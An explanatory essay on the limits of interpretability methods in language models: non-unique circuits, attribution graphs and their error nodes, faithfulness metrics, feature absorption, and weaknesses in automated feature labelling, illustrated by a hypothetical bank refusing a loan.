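How much the circuits have in common depends on how strictly we define a shared connection. The connections present in all five conditions recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Those present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This helps to explain why Chen, Jin and colleagues found almost no common core across twenty runs. A connection with an 80% chance of appearing in each independent run has only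 about a 1% chance of appearing in all twenty. The 4% overlap they found between two circuits is harder to explain this way, although they obtained it by penalising overlap.

The tests might have found no difference in function because they were too weak to detect one. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule was to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed in six of them that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The researchers ran their circuit analysis on those six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different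 rules. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these.

This is good evidence that the copying circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism. Small differences in the input can change which of several almost equally dispensable connections ACDC keeps. But the evidence comes from one model family and mostly from one simple task, though a smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement gave much the same result. ACDC also keeps or deletes each connection at all positions in the text at once, so it would miss differences in where the model uses a connection.

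Bayat Makou and colleagues' results are compatible with the models having independent pathways, but they say that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence for this. They cite earlier work by their co-author Subhabrata Dutta and others, which gives better evidence of parallel mechanisms in the open model Llama-2 7B. As that model reasoned step by step, several pathways produced the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text, such as the question or the worked examples.

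### Connections the diagram leaves out

A circuit diagram usually shows particular connections, but Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most studies test a larger circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Suppose the bank's diagram shows a head that reads the repayment history and passes it to one later component, but in the model that head connects to fifty. A source-level test leaves all fifty connections working, so if the model still refuses, the test has confirmed only the larger circuit that includes them all.

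Measuring accuracy at source level rather than edge level can inflate it greatly. For the connections common to all five conditions in the largest Pythia model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model the difference was 22 points. The complete circuits had less room for inflation because they were already much more accurate at edge level.

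Source-level evaluation also hides the fact that different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well. Two circuits with the same components but different connections are identical under this test, so they get the same score.

### The Lion King neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Neel Nanda thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

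*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one of the essay's examples, a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The open model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". Goodfire used an attribution graph to find a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons. When it removed them, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

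Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, but asks how much of the group was necessary and whether other neurons could have done the same. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The resulting preprint is a small, single-author study using models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

Its first experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual control and still have nothing to do with the content of the question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased questions and ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their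 values from other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contained information about specific capitals.

A content-matched control replaces the activations with values from comparable inputs. The bank's researchers could take the neurons they labelled "missed repayments" and insert the values from an applicant who has never missed a repayment. If zeroing the neurons changes the decision but inserting these values does not, the researchers have little reason to believe the label. A comparison with random neurons cannot reveal this problem, because most of those neurons do not affect the decision.

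The second experiment is closer to the Lion King riddle. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model must get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B) each answered 10 or 11 of the questions well enough for those questions to be included. For each one, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model's preferred answer switched to the intermediate one, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases. Changing random neurons instead never caused a switch.

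Few of these switches needed all 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that could switch the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some questions, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could switch the answer. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group switched the answer in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

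Two such subsets need not be two mechanisms. Yavuz found that the effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose the model's logit for "Scar" is 2 higher than its logit for "Simba", and each of eight neurons can shift this gap by 0.6 towards "Simba". Any four of them are enough, so the eight contain two separate subsets that work. If the gap is 2.8, five are needed, and any two sets of five must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the gap has changed. Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small gap and for 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large gaps after seeing some of the data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

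The experiment also measures what is enough to *change* an answer, which is different from what was enough to produce it. Patching lowered the score of "Scar" and raised that of "Simba". Even if patching either of two groups has this effect, the model may have had only one way of reaching "Scar".

These results don't refute Goodfire's demonstration, because Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons or its much larger model, and mostly used patching where Goodfire used removal. In Yavuz's second experiment, the selected neurons affected other questions far less than the questions they were selected for, so those groups were not interchangeable with any other. Goodfire's 18 neurons may be equally specific. Replacing their activations with values from riddles about other films would be a good way to test this.

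Yavuz's models typically got two-step questions wrong by stopping at the first step, even without an intervention. An intervention that only disrupted the second step could therefore also produce "Simba", so that answer is not conclusive by itself.

### When uniqueness does not matter

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues also mention a dispute over interventions that can activate dormant pathways and so may misrepresent how a model works. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still support prediction and manipulation, so the two sides were partly judging explanations by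 different standards.

The reply works for an engineer who only wants fewer refusals and does not care whether another circuit would have served as well. It also works for a researcher who wants to predict which applications the model will refuse, if the competing circuits give the same predictions for those applications.

A circuit's accuracy on the test set is not enough to support the manager's claim about this one refusal. If one circuit starts from the repayment history and another from the applicant's nationality, and both reproduce every decision in the test set, they are equally good for predicting similar decisions but imply different reasons for this refusal.

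Even so, the manager does not need a unique circuit. If twenty valid circuits differ in hundreds of connections but all start from the repayment history, their differences don't change the reason for the refusal. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select, which takes little compute. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence if they all used the same method, since a method that misses one kind of route may miss it every time.

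It would be better to search deliberately for a competing explanation. The researchers could repeat the search with a penalty for using anything connected with repayments, much as Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised connections they had already found. If a circuit based on nationality then passes the same tests, they will have a specific alternative to investigate. They would still need to show that it contributes to refusals in the intact model, and doesn't just work when everything else is switched off.

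## How much of the computation, and how many inputs, an explanation covers

A search for a nationality circuit can fail even if the bank's model uses nationality. The diagram may leave out the part of the computation that uses it, or the model may use it only for applicants whose files nobody tested. Coverage therefore has two parts: how much of the computation on a single input the explanation accounts for, and how many inputs it holds for. A detailed graph of one refusal may be useless for the next applicant, while a rough circuit may predict thousands of refusals but account for only a small part of the computation behind each.

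### How to build an attribution graph

The attribution graph in the Dallas example explains a single input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic makes these graphs. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at each layer read the model's running sum of activations, and can then contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, and $W^{k\to\ell}$ contains the weights from those features to layer $\ell$, the transcoder estimates the output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ as

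$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{k}.$$

Replacing the real MLP outputs with these estimates produces a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on half of the prompts. The researchers excluded the easiest prompts, those on which the original model's confidence was at least 80%.

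They correct the copy for the particular prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token), its normalisation scale factors, and the gap between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's estimate. In the copy, they hold the attention patterns and scale factors at the recorded values and add the gaps back in as error terms. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

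Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the arithmetic simple, because the input to each feature becomes a plain sum. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

which is the source's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input.

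The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, and delete the least influential nodes and edges. Their default settings typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. They do not measure how much of the behaviour the final, hand-grouped diagrams explain, because these diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

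### Error nodes and frozen attention

An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and token. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing the output backwards has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

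The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and 10% of the input to each step comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. In one sample graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.61, so 39% of the influence begins at error nodes. When they made the same graph with a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness fell only to 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

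Sometimes the errors hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal.

Neither score measures the largest omission, which concerns attention. The graph includes the information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Their graph traces the model's answer, "B", to features for the letter B beside the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step worked through attention. They found many cases in which this limitation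 made their graphs "essentially useless". In the bank's model, a head might attend to the repayment history only when the applicant is foreign. The graph would then show that repayments led to the refusal, but not that nationality played a part.

The graph may also be wrong about the parts it includes, because it describes the copy, not the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in both models and found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

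These gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on only about a quarter of their prompts. They say that even for those prompts, the mechanisms they highlight are a small fraction of what the model does.

### Later work on the gaps

Other groups have since made the method easier to use. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs, including error nodes, for any model that has suitable transcoders. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how to group features automatically. On two examples about capital cities, the resulting subgraphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and an average replacement score of 0.53, so much of the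 influence remained untraced even on a commonly used test case.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that newer kinds of SAE and transcoder have made features easier to interpret but have not helped explain the error term, which might be irreducible.

There has been more progress on explaining attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces why a head attended to a particular token. It splits the output of every earlier component into pieces, one for each direction that the head can read. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, and treats the removed pieces as the signals that caused the attention. ACC++ runs the original model once, without a replacement model, so it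 has no reconstruction errors. However, it does not trace what made an MLP block send a signal. An attribution graph has roughly the opposite gap, since it traces the MLP computation but not why a head attended to a token.

### What an average of 0.95 can hide

The second kind of coverage concerns inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit on many inputs and report an average. For the Mary-and-John task, let $\Delta_M(x)$ be the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names on input $x$, and let $\Delta_C(x)$ be the difference when only the circuit is working. The circuit's normalised faithfulness on that input is

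$$f(x) = \frac{\Delta_C(x)}{\Delta_M(x)}.$$

When the full model gets the answer right, a score of 1 means that the circuit puts the right name ahead of the wrong one by the same margin as the model does. A score of 0 means that the two names are tied, and a negative score means that the wrong name is ahead.

A circuit with an average score of 0.95 over 100 inputs might score 0.95 on every input, or it might score 1 on 95 inputs and fail completely, scoring 0, on the other five. Because scores can exceed 1, it might also score 1.1 on 90 inputs and $-0.4$ on the other ten, giving the wrong answer on those ten. If the inputs it fails on are the foreign applicants, the bank's explanation fails for the people it most needs to cover.

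A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the two methods on the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for the Mary-and-John task. Wang's team averaged the logit differences first and then divided the circuit's average by the model's, which gave 87%. Dividing first and then averaging gave much higher percentages. For example, if the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, with an average of 138%. The ratio can become very large when the model barely prefers either name, and Miller and colleagues saw scores on individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on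 average but not on many individual prompts.

Their results also show that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to compute. If researchers replace everything outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit must compute that the next word should be a name. If they use averages from similar sentences instead, the averages already contain that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is right. For the bank, averages over other loan files would preserve anything the files have in common. If all those applicants were foreign, the effect of being foreign would remain outside the circuit, and the test could not reveal that the circuit depends on it. Many studies also leave extra connections in when they test a circuit, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can greatly inflate the scores.

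### Kisses, necklaces and other hard cases

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits do worst. It examined the Mary-and-John circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and a docstring circuit that predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each task, it combined 1,000 ordinary inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, which supplied the activations outside the circuit, and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities diverged from the full model's. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical.

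| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst Mary-and-John sentences involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active in romantic ones. The greater-than circuit did better, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answer matched the model's.

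This test was harsher than the original ones. In the earlier dataset, a sentence and its corrupted partner differed only in the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ, which may partly explain why even the average divergences are large. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared a single corrupted input, so they mostly reflect that input rather than seven separate failures. The romantic sentences are better evidence of a real gap, because the pattern was even clearer in earlier runs that kept the corrupted input fixed.

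They also calculated that a test needs 1,049 independent samples for the sample's 99.5th percentile to have a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. With only 100 random inputs, a circuit that fails on 3% of inputs still has about a 5% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of passing on all of them. These calculations apply only to inputs drawn from the same source as the test set. Here, the dataset contained just eight objects that John could give to Mary.

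Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict standards for circuits. On a random input, the circuit and the full model should have about the same chance of outperforming each other. The performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that engineers had built into small transformers met all three. Of four circuits from trained models, the one for copying repeated text met two, the docstring circuit met one, and the Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits met none.

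Each of those two circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They failed the second standard because the rest of the model still carried information relevant to the task, which would happen if there were a parallel route. Their failure on the first standard is less serious than it sounds, because a circuit that regularly does slightly better than the model also fails. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a circuit with a real fault passes their first two tests, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

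### Families of prompts

Faithfulness may be uneven partly because a single circuit is being used to describe several. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for each Mary-and-John prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by similarity. Their prompts varied in wording and in the order of the names. The correct answer, Mary, is the first name in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

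In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups, one for each order, but in Pythia-160M they fell into a larger number of smaller groups that followed the wording. The kind of variation that matters can therefore differ between models, so researchers cannot safely choose test inputs for one model based on another.

In GPT-2, the two groups shared many components. The same name-mover head copied the answer to the output in both, but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head relied on vaguer signals about repetition and sentence structure. A diagram showing only which heads took part would omit this difference. The difference may also be connected to an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that the published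 circuit was consistently more faithful when the right name came second.

The copying experiments with rare and common words showed that different circuits do not always perform different computations. The signals entering the name-mover head are better evidence of a difference than the grouping alone, because they differ in content. But a language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed their test for interpretability, and only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

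The bank should trace refusals separately for different kinds of applicant before averaging the results. One circuit may account for refusals of applicants with local addresses and another for refusals of those with foreign addresses, even if both circuits share the same final components.

### Features that stay silent

A graph can include only features on the transcoder's list, and by default it shows only the active ones. If the "foreign applicant" feature was inactive, that doesn't show that nationality played no part in the refusal, because a feature can be inactive for several other reasons.

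In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024, a general feature is inactive on certain inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that is active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

The SAE's training objective encourages this. Suppose the model represents an ordinary American city by a direction $g$, and New York by $g+n$, where $n$ is whatever is special about New York. An SAE could learn one feature for $g$ and another for $n$, and use both to rebuild New York's activation. Or it could learn a "New York" feature that points along $g+n$ and already includes the fact that New York is an American city. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature. If $g$ and $n$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and the penalty is the sum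 of the feature strengths, the penalty is 2 for the first option and about 1.41 for the second. Training therefore favours the second, which leaves the "American city" feature inactive for New York. In the same way, a "foreign applicant" feature could be inactive on a Brazilian's file because a "Brazilian applicant" feature has absorbed it.

The general feature may not exist. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Larger transcoders, which leave less of the computation unexplained, tended to have narrower features, so explaining more of the computation can mean that each feature covers fewer inputs.

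Chance also affects which features are on the list. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. A nationality feature might be on one list and missing from another, even though the model is the same. The missing information may be spread over other features or hidden in the error nodes. Transcoders may well have the same problem, because their training objective is similar. Franco and colleagues mention such instability as a drawback of methods that rely on a learned stand-in for the model.

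Sometimes a feature's inactivity is part of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan must therefore cover why those features are inactive. The researchers identified these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active for at least one of the two names.

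When this feature is inactive, it adds nothing to the transcoder's reconstruction on this input. How strongly that suggests the model didn't use the concept depends on how reliably the feature detects it. Suppose the feature is active only when the model uses nationality, and a researcher starts with a 50% probability that the model used nationality on a certain file. If the feature is active in 95% of the cases where the model uses nationality, finding it inactive lowers the probability to about 5%, but if it is active in only half of those cases, the probability is still one in three.

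The detection rate is hard to measure because the researcher needs an independent way to know when the model uses the concept. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for a rhyme word before the model began the line ending with it, which suggested that the model was planning. In the other half, they found none and could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.

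## How features get their labels, and how the labels fail

Even when a feature is active, a researcher has to know what it stands for. People cannot read through the activations of millions of features, so language models now write most of the labels. No person may have checked the label "missed repayments" in the bank's circuit diagram.

### From activating texts to a published label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard labelling procedure in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers run the model on many texts and record where a feature is most active. They show some of those texts to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short label describing what the texts have in common. Another language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature will be active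 in new texts. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score. Researchers then publish the labels in a directory such as Neuronpedia.

In the original version, called simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues later introduced two tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer picks out the texts on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in each text fit the label. Neuronpedia runs a version of this group's software. The research group Transluce has its explainer write several labels for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

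### Every "stop", or only "don't stop"

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 text snippets, and its label fits 1,000 snippets, including all 100 active ones. The label's recall, the share of active snippets that it fits, is 100%. Its precision, the share of the snippets it fits on which the feature is active, is only 10%.

Now suppose the test consists of 50 active snippets and 50 silent ones chosen at random. A scorer that applies the label correctly gets all the active snippets right. The label fits 900 of the 9,900 silent snippets, or 9.1%, so the scorer gets four or five of the 50 silent ones wrong. The label scores about 95%, even though the feature would be silent on nine out of ten snippets of ordinary text that fit the label.

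In general, let $R$ be the recall, $f$ the share of silent snippets that the label fits, and $\pi$ the share of all snippets on which the feature is active. Then

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{R + (1-f)}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Test accuracy does not depend on $\pi$. If the feature were active on only one snippet in 10,000 and $R$ and $f$ stayed the same, the label would still score 95%, but its precision would be about 0.1%.

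In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that predicts activity on every "stop" still gets a high simulation score, because that score depends much more on recall than on precision. They add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

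A label may leave out the part that matters most. Suppose the bank's feature is active only on files that combine missed repayments with a foreign address, which make up a tenth of all files with missed repayments. Every text the explainer is given mentions missed repayments, so it may well produce the label "missed repayments" and leave out the address. This label would have the same recall and precision as the one above, and the diagram would not show the role of nationality.

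A test with hard negatives would reveal the error. If all 50 snippets that don't activate the feature fitted the label, the scorer would get every one of them wrong and its accuracy would fall to 50%. But someone has to find those snippets, and Gao and colleagues say that measuring precision is extremely expensive when GPT-4 does the scoring.

An alternative method that takes less compute replaces the English label with word patterns. It takes a text on which the feature is active and finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature. It then checks which of the remaining words it can replace with filler. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right when they predicted activity but missed almost half of it. For another, both figures were about 0.05. Word patterns are too simple to describe many features, but measuring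 their precision takes little compute.

### Strong and weak activations

Explainers mostly receive the texts on which a feature is most active, sometimes with a few on which it is less active. Suppose the bank's feature has an activation of 10 on files with missed repayments and 2 on any file that mentions a transfer from abroad. The explainer may receive only files of the first kind and label the feature "missed repayments". In an attribution graph, the weaker activation would still contribute a fifth as much as the stronger one, so the graph for a file with a foreign transfer and no missed repayments would show a contribution from "missed repayments".

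The evidence on how often a feature's weak activations differ in meaning from its strong ones is indirect. Gao and colleagues compared a standard SAE with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. Word patterns had more than 1.5 times the recall on the TopK features, with only slightly lower precision. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations. If so, some weak activations in a standard SAE do not fit the pattern that the strong ones suggest.

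### One sentence in two alphabets

A label may also fit only the kinds of text the explainer saw. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text between the two letter by letter without changing the language, wording or meaning.

Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. For each sentence, he selected features that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, because a feature that responds to both probably tracks something about the meaning. He kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders", and counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

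| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English ones. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three of the four forms of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic form. Smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web.

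The comparison with English exaggerates the gap because Karne selected features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. This selection cannot explain the difference between the two alphabets, which he treated alike. However, he checked activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature he counted as missing may have been active earlier. A more general feature may also have replaced the missing one, which is the reverse of feature absorption.

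Labels from two different explainers gave nearly the same results, so a better explainer would probably not have helped. "Olympic athletes" may fairly describe what activates the feature, but it doesn't indicate where the feature stops working. If the bank's "foreign applicant" feature was labelled using English documents, its failure to activate on a file with letters in Serbian would be weak evidence that the model ignored nationality.

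### What activates a feature, and what the feature does

Even a perfect description of the texts that activate a feature leaves out how the feature changes the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more words connected with war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in business contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

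They compared the usual input-based labels with two kinds of output-based label. For the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's activations into logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer then wrote a label from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. For the second, they raised the feature's activation on 32 random passages and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

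Each label then had to pass two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active on average on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature while it continued openings such as "I think", and repeated this with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

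Input-based labels usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels on the output test. The gaps were often large, reaching 15–30%. This fits an earlier finding that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite. Jing Huang and colleagues found that neurons from the 2023 OpenAI study had no causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

Neither test is strict. A label that predicts activity on every "stop" could pass the input test if just one of the five sentences contained "don't stop". The output test is noisy, and it pushes the feature to an artificially high activation, which may not have the same effect as a normal one.

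For the bank, this difference could reverse the explanation of a refusal. A feature might be correctly labelled "foreign address" because of the files that activate it, but make a refusal less likely. An explanation of the refusal has to include the feature's effect, which can't be read from an input-based label. Intervening on the circuit can reveal that effect, which is why replacing "Texas" with "California" gave better evidence than the labels.

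### Good scores without the label

A high score should mean that the label helped the scorer predict where the feature is active. But in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) found that simple rules can get high scores without using the label or the text.

He examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The active examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token, exactly in the middle, so that token is nearly always marked. In the silent examples, the software marks tokens at random but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and silent examples) of 97.9%, compared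 with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them using the version of the software he believes was in use. If he has the wrong seed, the marks on the silent examples would be in different places. If they were placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 88.0%, and he could no longer show that it beats the language models. But a rule that uses only the number of marks does not depend on the seed, and it scored 96.9%.

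Other test sets have different shortcuts. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software always marks one position in the silent examples, which allows a rule to score 97.8%. In addition, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature were already in the explainer's input when it wrote the label. In OpenAI's files from 2023, the five texts with the strongest activations come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Chen noticed this ordering only after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was never given it.

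The scorers may not have used the shortcut, even though it was available. For each of three language models, Chen found 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, and the models usually gave the right one. He also ran a comparison using Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples to 0.331 on ordinary text without the position cue, though differences in the length and mix of the examples may explain part of the drop. The ranking of the 49 features stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen concludes that he has not shown that the shortcut changes which features look well explained. The comparison used only one scorer and one SAE, but it suggests that the scores may be more useful for comparing features than for judging a single label.

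### Labels for an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The copies therefore contained nothing learned for a label to describe. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test.

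In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Both scored much better than the labels for a control that fed the model new random noise for each occurrence of a word. The difference between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models.

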